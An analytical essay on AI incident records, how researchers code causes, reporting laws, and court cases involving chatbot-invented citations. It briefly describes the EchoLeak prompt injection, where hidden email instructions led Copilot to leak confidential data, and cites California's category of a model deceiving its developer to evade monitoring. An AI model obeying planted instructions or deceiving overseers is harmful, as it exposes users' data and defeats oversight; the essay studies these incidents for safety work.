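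The dates in the AI Incident Database have a similar bias. Editors use the date of the harmful event or, for a continuing harm, the date when it first occurred. If they can't establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the news article. None of these is the date of a cause. If a law firm stops checking citations in January and one of its lawyers files a brief with an invented case in June, the entry will be dated June. A timeline made from such entries can't show an organisational cause coming first, even when one did.

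### Errors that somebody caught

Incident records can't show how often model failures spread, even if every recorded incident is described perfectly, because they leave out most of the failures that didn't spread. Suppose two chatbots produce false housing figures, and a database records every false figure that causes harm. Without a count of the harmless false figures, a reader couldn't work out what share of each chatbot's false figures caused harm.

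| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| False figures | 100 | 10,000 |
| Caught before they did harm | 90 | 9,990 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Share that spread | 10% | 0.1% |

The two chatbots have the same number of incidents, but an error from chatbot A is a hundred times as likely to spread. Someone who sees only the recorded incidents cannot tell the two cases apart, even though they need different remedies. Chatbot A's users need better checks. Chatbot B's users already catch nearly every error, so they would gain more from a chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

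The rules for admitting incidents can also create the appearance of a cascade. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an invented legal citation normally becomes an incident only when it enters a consequential legal process, such as a court filing or advice a client relies on. If a researcher found that 95% of recorded citation errors had reached a court, that figure would mostly reflect the editors' rules and would be little evidence of how often such errors reach courts.

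Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell by 22%. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a talk about the OECD monitor, reports that the number of incidents is growing but is stable as a share of all the AI-related events the monitor detects. Using this share helps correct for the growing amount of news about AI, but it doesn't give a rate per use or per error, because most uses and errors never make the news.

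Coverage is also uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reports to be overrepresented, and warn that records may miss harm inside private organisations. Richards and colleagues suspect that the records' focus on police technology partly reflects the interests of a few editors who submitted many of the reports. They found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by its sound.

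Surveys don't depend on press coverage. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. But surveys can only count incidents that managers know about and will admit to, and a company's own monitoring misses some. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

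### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues set out what would help to explain an incident involving an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser:

- Activity logs contain the instructions the agent received, the web pages and other material it read, any written reasoning, and its actions.
- System documentation records the exact version of the model, how the developer trained it and what has changed since. Investigators may also need access to the system itself so that they can recreate the incident.
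- Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, who gave it access, and any errors that occurred.

They apply this to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it.

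Public documents show that Copilot's safeguards did not stop the malicious email or the release of the data, but they don't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a request from the user or recognised the difference and followed them anyway. Logs and any written reasoning might settle this, although a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. The history of changes to Copilot's defences would help show whether Microsoft fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one version of the attack.

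This evidence can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers could have it store nothing. There are good privacy reasons for such limits, but if an incident comes to light after two months, its logs may already be gone.

Complete logs would still not be enough to test the cascade model. They could show that an agent deleted a customer's files and had permission to do so, but not that the company had granted the permission to meet a deadline or that an engineer had objected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends also keeping organisational records, such as who approved a change, which risks the company knowingly accepted, and how staff were supposed to raise concerns. Without these records, better evidence about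 the AI model could make its part in incidents look even larger.

### What the law asks for

Mandatory reports could supply some of this information. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, suggests that a mandatory federal repository would collect first-hand, validated reports. But existing laws are much narrower in scope than the databases.

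The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describing the rules in July 2026, gives the reporting deadlines as 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

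California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
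2. A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last kind requires no harm, but it excludes cases where a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition.

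The housing story would probably not trigger a report under any of these laws, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no model escaped control. The laws would also produce few reports of caught errors, since the EU definition excludes them and the Californian one includes only a rare and extreme kind.

For the incidents they cover, legal reports could contain far more about causes than a news article. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplements the AI Act with commitments for companies that sign the code. Under its third draft, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, companies would report "the chain of events" that led to a serious incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, along with a root cause analysis. The EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence it should use.

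This wording presupposes a chain, but not one that starts with the model. The draft's phrase "directly or indirectly" would allow a company to begin its account with a decision to cut testing. But the company chooses where to begin. Leveson argues that an "initiating event" is only where the investigator stopped looking, and this applies with more force when the investigator may also be at fault. A developer has an obvious reason to describe a technical fault that it has already fixed, and may know very little about how a customer's staff used the product.

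Ezell and colleagues' own framework is similarly limited because it has no separate category for supervision or management. It borrows from aviation accident analysis, where one widely used method traces a pilot's unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. In their version, the AI agent takes the pilot's place, and its errors arise from how developers designed the system and the circumstances in which it worked. An investigator can still trace design choices back to the developer.

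A reporting form could record the chain of events, along with who was responsible for preventing the harm, what information they had at the time, and which earlier decisions had weakened the safeguards. This would be fair to both accounts, because the answers could support either one.

### What happened afterwards

The changes a company makes after an incident could also help test the two accounts' predictions about recurrence. Editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses in 2023, but when Richards and colleagues examined the database in March 2025, they found tagged responses for only 48 of its 962 incidents.

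Most of these tags were also misleading. The database defines a response as a public, official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the AI, but 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not meet this definition. Many described the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and others quoted a company's reply to a journalist. The few official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Richards and colleagues write that in these responses the companies said they intended to learn, but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

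Some of the unofficial replies are more informative because they dispute where the fault lay. An algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer said that customers could adjust the model for their own practice. If that is right, at least part of the problem may have come from how the hospital set up the model. But the developer had an interest in saying so, and a quotation in a news report isn't enough to establish where the fault lay.

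Popchanovska and colleagues looked at a much larger sample and used a language model to extract what people did after each incident. They could classify responses in 6,893 of the 9,705 entries. Between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database, fell into types that an earlier list of AI safeguards had not treated separately, such as lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation and product withdrawals. Only 288 labels, about 1% of the total, recorded a company denying responsibility or avoiding action. The researchers use STAMP to interpret denial as blocking the feedback that regulators and the public need.

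To check the method, a second language model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the rest had left out a qualification such as "reportedly" rather than invented an action. So the extraction is reasonably reliable, but the articles are a poor guide to what companies eventually changed. The study used one article per incident, normally the first linked to it, which may well predate any repair. Retraining, new monitoring and changes to internal procedures often never become public, whereas lawsuits and fines usually do. The study also did not check whether companies did what they had announced, or whether it worked.

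The AI Incident Database could help show whether a problem recurs, because editors can mark a new incident as a "variant" of an earlier one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A series of variants after an announced repair would suggest that the repair failed or missed the real problem. But Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so two incidents attributed to the same chatbot may involve different models. A lack of variants is even harder to interpret, since the harm may have stopped or journalists may have stopped writing about it.

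## How many recorded incidents begin with a model failure?

Despite these gaps, several research teams have used incident records to count causes. Some counted how often a model failure was among the causes, and others counted how often it was the main one. None directly counted how many incidents began with a model failure.

The results vary widely. In five studies from 2025 and 2026, between 15% and about 50% of incidents involved a failure of the model itself. A sixth study placed 84% of its incidents at a layer that includes the model and much else. The researchers looked at different incidents and used different lists of causes and different rules for choosing among several causes of the same incident.

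### Three counts that disagree

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries. Two coders recorded who was harmed, what the harm was, and every failure mode that applied, meaning each way the system, its makers, its users or its setting went wrong.

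| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false claims presented as fact (56), failure to meet users' expectations (36) |
| Design | 112 | Problems with how developers collected data (86), poor training data (25) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer had not foreseen (6) |

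The development and evaluation group comes closest to model failure, and it covers 24% of the incidents. Problems with use appear in 60%.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. Many of these involved deepfakes, such as a cloned voice used to impersonate a company's chief executive and steal money, or fake pornography of a real person. Deepfakes fit the cascade model badly because the harm begins with a person's decision rather than a mistake by the AI. In incidents that harmed the system's users, the most common failure was hallucination, which fits the cascade model much better.

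*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, by Junfeng Jiao and colleagues, covers 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 suffered harm or plausibly could have. The coders gave each incident one primary code, meaning the single cause that a study assigns when its rules allow only one:

- 779 incidents (59%) went to human, organisational and contextual failures in deployment, such as breaking the rules on children's data or designing a chatbot to seem like a friend.
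- 297 (22%) went to misuse, most of it malicious.
- 196 (15%) went to the model's behaviour. Unreliable performance (128) was much more common than hallucination (47).
- 59 (4%) went to privacy and data handling.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) studied 62 incidents involving AI agents and gave 52 of them (84%) a primary code at the single-agent layer, which looks like the opposite result. CASE has four layers, each with its own discipline: control theory, complex adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations. These only partly match the four levels of model, individual, organisation and institution.

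| CASE layer | What it covers | Nearest level | Primary code | Involved at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single agent | The model, plus its instructions, permissions, spending limits and safeguards | Model and organisation | 52 | 53 |
| 2. Groups of agents | Errors that spread between agents through messages or shared memory | None | 7 | 17 |
| 3. People supervising agents | Whether supervisors have the time, information and authority to step in | Individual and organisation | 2 | 43 |
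| 4. Operations | Deployment, monitoring, costs and the ability to undo changes | Organisation | 1 | 49 |

The 84% includes incidents that didn't begin with a model failure, because layer 1 covers much more than the model. If a company lets an agent transfer money without approval, CASE treats that as a layer 1 problem because a well-designed agent would not have the permission, even though the company chose to grant it. Outsiders also start many layer 1 incidents, for example by hiding instructions in a document so that an agent leaks data or sends them money. CASE has no layer for courts, regulators or other institutions, so it can't show whether harm reaches them.

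The primary codes place 52 of the 62 incidents at layer 1, but the last column of the table shows that 51 of the 62 (82%) involved more than one layer. Of the 52 incidents coded at layer 1, 36 also involved supervision and 43 also involved operations.

### One incident under three rules

The two studies that assign primary codes choose them differently. Jiao and colleagues record the failure most directly implicated in the harm. Telukunta and colleagues record the lowest-numbered layer that would have stopped the event if it had worked properly, so an incident goes to layer 1 whenever a better-designed agent could have prevented it.

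An invented incident shows how much this matters. An electricity supplier uses an AI agent to deal with unpaid bills.

- On 3 February, the supplier cuts the team that reviews the agent's decisions from six people to two.
- On 20 February, a manager lets the agent schedule disconnections itself, leaving reviewers one day to cancel them.
- On 9 March, the agent misreads a payment record and schedules a disconnection for a family that has paid.
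- On 10 March, a reviewer with 400 cases to check does not get to this one.
- On 11 March, the family loses its electricity.

| Rule | Result | Does the incident seem to begin with the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal failure | Inadequate oversight | No |
| Lowest layer that could have stopped it | Single agent | Yes |
| Every cause, with its date | Organisation (3 and 20 February), model (9 March), individual (10 March) | No |

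A coder using the proximal rule would probably choose the missed review, because it was the last thing to go wrong. CASE's rule places the incident at layer 1, because the harm would not have happened if the agent had double-checked payments or been unable to schedule disconnections. The missed review becomes a secondary code. A coder who records every cause with its date finds that two of the organisation's decisions came before the model failure.

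Only the third rule can test whether the model failure came first, but it requires dates that incident records rarely contain. The coder also has to decide how far back to look. If the coder starts with the misread payment, the incident counts as beginning with the model.

Even with perfect records, the proximal rule can't show how many incidents begin with a model failure. Suppose the cascade model is right, and every incident starts with a wrong output that a user trusts and an organisation then fails to check. The organisation's failure is closest to the harm, so coders who follow the rule will record few model failures. The 15% in the study of children is therefore weak evidence against the cascade model.

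The 84% in CASE is equally weak evidence for it. Telukunta and colleagues had expected many more primary codes at layers 2 and 3. They explain that their rule pushes codes towards layer 1 "by construction" and base their argument on the secondary codes instead.

Coders also have to interpret these rules. In one worked example, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The primary code is a reliability failure in the AI system. Jiao and colleagues note the lack of human confirmation before the armed response as a contributing failure, but do not count it. Another coder could reasonably have made the missing confirmation the primary code, because it came after the detector's mistake and was closer to the harm. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity to the procedure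 around it.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in the services that run AI models, has a simpler rule. If several factors contributed to an incident, coders choose the one that appears first in the incident summary. This is easy to apply consistently, but it gives whoever writes the summary a lot of influence over the result. Coders would blame the agent for the electricity incident if the summary opened with the misread payment, but the supplier if it opened with the staff cuts.

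Coders who can assign several codes to an incident don't have to choose a single cause, but they may still miss some causes. Li and colleagues allowed any number of codes, yet the totals for their four groups add up to only 540 across 499 incidents. If every incident got at least one code, at most 41 incidents (8%) had codes from more than one group. One likely reason is that the coders were looking for the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", which would rarely include a manager's decision to cut staff months earlier.

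### What counts as the model's fault

People who classify incidents can choose only from the causes on their list. Li and colleagues started from a list that Raji and colleagues developed in 2022 from 283 incidents. That list dealt with engineering failures, and many of the generative AI incidents did not fit it. Li and colleagues therefore added failures related to use, which became the largest group in their results. With the original list, they would have had to describe deepfake fraud as an engineering failure or leave its cause blank.

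Studies can also put similar failures in different groups. Li and colleagues put "failure to comply with contextual norms" under development and evaluation. It covers cases where a system does not meet users' expectations, such as by producing gibberish. Jiao and colleagues put a failure mode with nearly the same name, "violation of contextual norms", under deployment. It is the largest failure mode in their study, with 398 incidents.

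One example is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app in 2023, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues blame the deployment rather than the model, which is reasonable because the same conversation might have been harmless with an adult. But the output was unsafe for the person who received it, so it also meets the definition of a model failure. If all 398 incidents moved to the model group, that group would grow from 15% to 45% of the total and deployment would shrink from 59% to 29%. This one boundary is therefore enough to change which group is larger, although many of the incidents probably should not move.

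Malicious use raises a similar problem, because the output is unsafe even when the model works perfectly. Counting such outputs as model failures could raise the share in Li and colleagues' study from 24% to as much as 63%.

Researchers can disagree about the cause of an incident even when they agree about the facts. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a filing contained legal citations that a chatbot had invented. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies this as a safety and compliance failure, because nobody had put a verification safeguard in place for such high-stakes work. Li and colleagues code incidents of this kind as both hallucination and improper use. *Evaluation Blindness* also describes a model that gives outdated regulatory information because the index of documents it searches is old, and classifies that as an integration failure. To the user, both would look like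 wrong answers from the AI.

Reports on medical devices have the same problem. Manufacturers and users report adverse events to the US Food and Drug Administration, and Lyell and colleagues used these reports in a 2023 study of devices with machine learning. More recently, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events for 36 devices, of which 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death. Malfunctions made up 94% of the events, but this doesn't establish that the technology was at fault 94% of the time.

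But the label "malfunction" describes the type of event and doesn't establish its cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines 275 reports about a blood glucose monitor. Of these, 231 are labeled "malfunction", but many attribute the problem to the user. In one case, the user had inserted an expired test strip cartridge. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also points to causes beyond the device. It found a higher risk of recall for devices whose reports described problems with use or contained too little information.

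### Different incidents, different causes

The studies also cover different incidents, so the coding rules can't explain the whole contrast between them. Jiao and colleagues took 86% of their cases from the OECD monitor, and a third of all their cases involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation of children. Telukunta and colleagues included only systems that plan and use software tools, and only incidents with enough technical detail to code. They took 26 of their 62 incidents from companies' own post-mortems and researchers' disclosures, which concentrate on technical causes. None of these studies coded the same incidents under each rule, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the samples.

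In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) coded all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, whatever kind of AI they involved. They found unreliable models in 50%, harmful or biased output in 32%, irresponsible or unintended use in 31%, and malicious use in 28%. The first two are both model failures and may overlap, so at least half of the incidents involved a model failure. That is more than twice the share in Li and colleagues' study, which also allowed several codes per incident, though the two studies are only partly comparable.

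Part of the difference probably comes from older kinds of AI. A typical reliability failure in Gao and colleagues' study is a self-driving car that runs a red light or misidentifies an object. That can happen without anyone intending harm, whereas generative AI is very useful to people who want to deceive others. The lists of causes differ too. Gao and colleagues based theirs on interviews with 16 software developers, who may think of technical problems more readily than of managers' decisions.

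The kind of AI also seems to matter. In an earlier study, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving many types of AI. According to Li and colleagues, that study found that most harms were not malicious and that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure mode and that most victims were third parties. They attribute the contrast to the difference between generative and traditional AI.

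Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, offers a broader view of how AI causes harm. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, studied more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and identified six mechanisms. In three of them, someone intends the harm:

- Harm by design: the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that creates fake nude images.
- AI misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose.
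- Attacks on AI systems: an attacker makes a system behave in a harmful way, for example by getting around its safeguards.

In the other three, nobody does:

- AI failure: the system makes an error, breaks down, gets worse over time or produces biased output.
- Failure of human oversight: a person who should catch a problem does not. In some crashes, driver-assistance software handed control back less than a second before impact.
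- Integration harm: a system works as intended but does damage in its setting. Starbucks used software to match shifts to expected customer numbers, and workers got unpredictable hours and incomes.

Integration harm is the clearest challenge to the cascade model, because it involves no model failure that could start the chain. It also resembles the idea from systems theory that harm can occur when no part has failed.

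Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents by the six mechanisms, allowing more than one per incident. AI failure was the most common, appearing in 89 incidents, or 45%. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' 50%. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to do harm.

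The results differ again for incidents that had a proper technical investigation. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents with documented root cause analyses, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. All involved systems with several interacting AI components, such as a chatbot that searches a company's documents before it answers. Coders recorded the boundary between components where each failure began. Document search accounted for 38 incidents, answer generation for 31, the use of outside tools for 29, and coordination between steps for 28.

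This study comes closer than the others to counting where incidents begin, and only 21% began where the model generates its answer. But every category is a part of the technical system, so the study has no category for failures that began with a manager. It also leaves out most incidents with external causes, such as an outage at a cloud provider.

| Incidents studied | Codes for each incident | Share with a failure of the model itself |
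|---|---|---|
| 874 involving any kind of AI | Several | At least 50% |
| 200 involving any kind of AI | Several | 45% |
| 499 involving generative AI | Several | 24% |
| 150 in systems with several AI components | One | 21% |
| 1,331 involving children | One | 15% |

The shares are highest in studies of all kinds of AI, lower in studies of generative AI, and lowest where coders could choose only one cause. The studies are too few and differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes.

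### How far the coders agree

If two people code the same incident differently, a count may depend on who did the coding. Researchers check for this by having independent coders classify the same incidents and measuring their inter-rater agreement. Simple percentages can mislead, because coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

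A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and also works with missing data or more than two coders.

Jiao and colleagues had two people independently code a random sample of 150 incidents. Alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, was 0.73 for the type of harm but only 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. Agreement on failure modes is at the bottom of that range, and Jiao and colleagues treat all findings that depend on the failure-mode coding as provisional.

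The broad totals may be more reliable than this suggests. The coders had most trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. The first two categories both count as deployment and the last two both count as misuse, so these disagreements would not change the group totals of 779 and 297. Random errors would also have to be very common to close the gap between deployment and model behaviour. If a quarter of the deployment cases belonged under model behaviour instead, deployment would still lead by 584 to 391.

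However, agreement between coders doesn't settle how to define a model failure. Two coders might both classify the My AI incident as a deployment failure because their instructions require it. Their alpha would be 1, but a researcher who defines model failure differently could still reject the result.

In the CASE study, AI models did the initial coding. Telukunta and colleagues first gave Claude Opus 4.8 two differently worded versions of the same instructions and got a kappa of 0.83. As they point out, this mainly shows that the wording made little difference, since one model is not two independent coders. They then gave the original instructions to a model from another company, GPT-5.6-terra. The two models disagreed on 32 of 363 candidate incidents, so they agreed on 91%. Most candidates did not belong in the study, and coders who reject most cases will often agree by chance. The published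 kappa of 0.64 implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement:

(0.91 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.64

Most disagreements were about whether a system was autonomous enough to include, so the kappa measures agreement about the study's scope more than about causes. The scope mattered because the check with the second model increased the number of incidents from 50 to 62. The first author resolved all the disagreements, and the primary layer changed for only one incident.

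Agreement on the secondary codes was much worse. Telukunta and colleagues measured the overlap between the two models' lists of layers on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and the average was 0.17. If one model listed supervision and operations and the other listed only supervision, the overlap would be 0.5.

That is a serious weakness, because the study's main argument depends on the secondary codes. The finding that 82% of incidents involved more than one layer could still hold, since the two models might agree that several layers were involved while disagreeing about which ones. The claims that 69% of layer 1 incidents also involved supervision and 83% also involved operations are much less certain.

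Gao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 after two practice rounds of 50 incidents each. This is reasonably good, but it also measures agreement on which causes were present, not on the order in which they acted.

### Causes that occur together

A study that records several causes for each incident can show which ones often occur together. Li and colleagues judged that hallucination and improper use were both necessary for the harm in incidents where invented citations reached a court. If they are right, either a more accurate chatbot or a more careful lawyer would have prevented it. But the codes for these causes don't show which problem started first. A lawyer's habit of not checking citations may be much older than the chatbot's mistake.

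The same is true of the combinations in CASE. Suppose an incident has codes for both the single agent and human supervision. The company may have cut its supervisors, so that nobody noticed when an agent made a mistake months later. Or the agent may have made its mistake first and set off thousands of alerts, which overwhelmed a team that had previously been large enough. The codes are the same whether the organisational cause or the model failure came first. A single earlier decision could also cause both problems, for example if a company rushed a launch and left no time to test the agent or train its supervisors.

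Percentages can't show the order of events either. Of the 52 incidents with a primary code at layer 1, 36 (69%) also involved supervision. The same 36 make up 84% of the 43 incidents that involved supervision. Telukunta and colleagues write that the coupling "runs downward from the control layer", and draw it as arrows from each primary layer to the secondary ones. But the direction of these arrows depends on the rule for choosing the primary code, and many of them would point the other way under a different rule.

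Li and colleagues are more careful about this, and describe their analysis as "strictly correlative". They seem to have become more cautious over time. In their preprint, they wrote that most incidents "are caused by use-related issues", but in the published version they wrote that most "are associated with use-related failures". Jiao and colleagues define a "harm-to-failure pathway" as two codes appearing in the same incident. They add that it does not imply a causal mechanism, although the term sounds like a sequence of events.

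## How does a model's error reach an institution?

Counts of causes don't show the order of events, but the documents from a single case sometimes do. The cases that best fit the cascade model involve false statements by chatbots, because people copy a false statement from one document into the next and each document has a date. Many of these cases come from courts, where the opposing side has a strong reason to check what a lawyer writes.

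### From a chatbot to a court filing

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the American case mentioned earlier, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and said that their subscription to a legal research service gave them little access to federal cases.

- On 1 March 2023, they filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. They had not confirmed that the decisions existed.
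- On 15 March, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of these decisions.
- On 25 April, the passenger's lawyers filed what they described as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too.
- On 22 June, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The lawyers' check failed twice, the second time because they relied on the chatbot to verify its own answers. The airline's lawyers and the judge then stopped the error. The error wasted their time, but no ruling relied on it.

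*Mata* is one of the early entries in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry normally requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on content invented by AI. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

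Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. Two features of these entries fit the cascade model poorly.

The first is that 885 of them (59%) involve people who represented themselves. There is no law firm in those cases, so the error passes from the chatbot to one person and then to the court. The second is that the records seldom identify the model. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". The court usually had good reason to infer that a chatbot invented the cases, but an outsider can't tell which chatbot it was or what the lawyer had asked it.

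A model's error can reach a court without a lawyer opening a chatbot. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) reports that the Guardian understood the case came from an AI answer produced during an internet search.

The database also offers a rough test of whether better models prevent this kind of harm. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, the decline is good evidence for the cascade model's fourth prediction, because the legal profession was not restructured over the same period.

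Other possible explanations are that lawyers have become more careful after three years of publicity and fines, or that the remaining errors are harder to spot. Recent quarters are also incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were for earlier decisions. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise.

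### When a court repeats the error

In *Mata* the court was the last check and caught the model's error, but a court missed one in a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Judge Watkins, 2025). The wife had asked the court to reopen her divorce on the grounds that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before it went through.

| Stage | What happened | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
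| After October 2023 | The husband's lawyer opposed the request and cited two cases that do not exist | The lawyer did not verify them |
| Trial court's order | The judge refused the request in an order that relied on the same two cases | The judge did not look them up |
| Appeal | The wife pointed out the fake cases. The husband's lawyer ignored this and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant | The lawyer did not correct the error after a warning |
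| 30 June 2025 | The Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500 | None |

This is close to an ideal cascade, because a false statement passed from a lawyer's filing into a court's decision, and a person lost a ruling that relied on it. But the Court of Appeals only suspected that the lawyer had used AI. It wrote that it could "only speculate" about this, and it made no finding on who or what had put the fake cases into the order. The model failure that should start the chain is therefore an inference.

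The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order and then sign it, a practice that long predates chatbots. An invented case can enter a ruling this way because the judge may adopt the lawyer's text without researching the law separately. It is unclear whether the fake cases changed the result. The judge might have refused the request on the basis of real cases, and the Court of Appeals said that it could not meaningfully review the question.

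In two other American rulings from 2025, the errors arose inside the court. Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in June that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included invented quotations. An intern had used ChatGPT without permission, as Heise's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* describes. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, gives the later history of that order:

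- On 20 July 2025, Wingate's court issued the order. It listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that were not in the law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and the draft had skipped the usual review.
- On 22 July, the state's lawyers pointed out errors. The court replaced the order with a corrected version, gave it the original date, and called the mistakes "clerical".
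- In August, Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction against parts of the law.
- On 21 October, after questions from a senator, he explained the clerk's use of AI and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".
- On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge.

Even the corrected version cited a case that does not exist. A local newspaper, Mississippi Today, publicly questioned that citation in July 2025, 15 months before the appeals court acted on the warning.

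Both judges said their staff would normally have put the drafts through several stages of review. Heise notes that neither explained why this had not happened. If review would have caught the errors, its absence explains the harm as well as the model's failure does. Wingate had an interest in describing the incident as a lapse by his staff, though his account also reflects badly on his office.

The Mississippi case shows how hard it can be to decide whether an AI error changed an outcome. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that an appeals judge asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. The appeals court's opinion also suggested a different explanation, that the lower court had ignored and manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda", as quoted in Arrington's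 (2026) *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. If so, the AI supplied material for a decision that the judge already favoured, and more accurate material might have led to the same injunction. The policy motive is the appeals court's suspicion rather than an established fact, and the court did not rule on whether the Mississippi law is constitutional.

### How many errors get into rulings?

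Charlotin's database contains far more errors in filings than in rulings. In August 2025, The Washington Times (2025) counted four judicial rulings among nearly 250 cases worldwide, or less than 2%. In October, it counted three judges and 118 lawyers in the United States. A year later, according to Vaquill, only about 20 of the 1,492 American entries named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented person as the party using AI. These included expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges.

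These figures suggest that courts stop most of the invented citations that anyone detects. They don't measure what share of all invented citations gets into rulings, because the database records the fake cases that judges notice in filings, and one that a judge accepts is discovered only if somebody checks the ruling afterwards.

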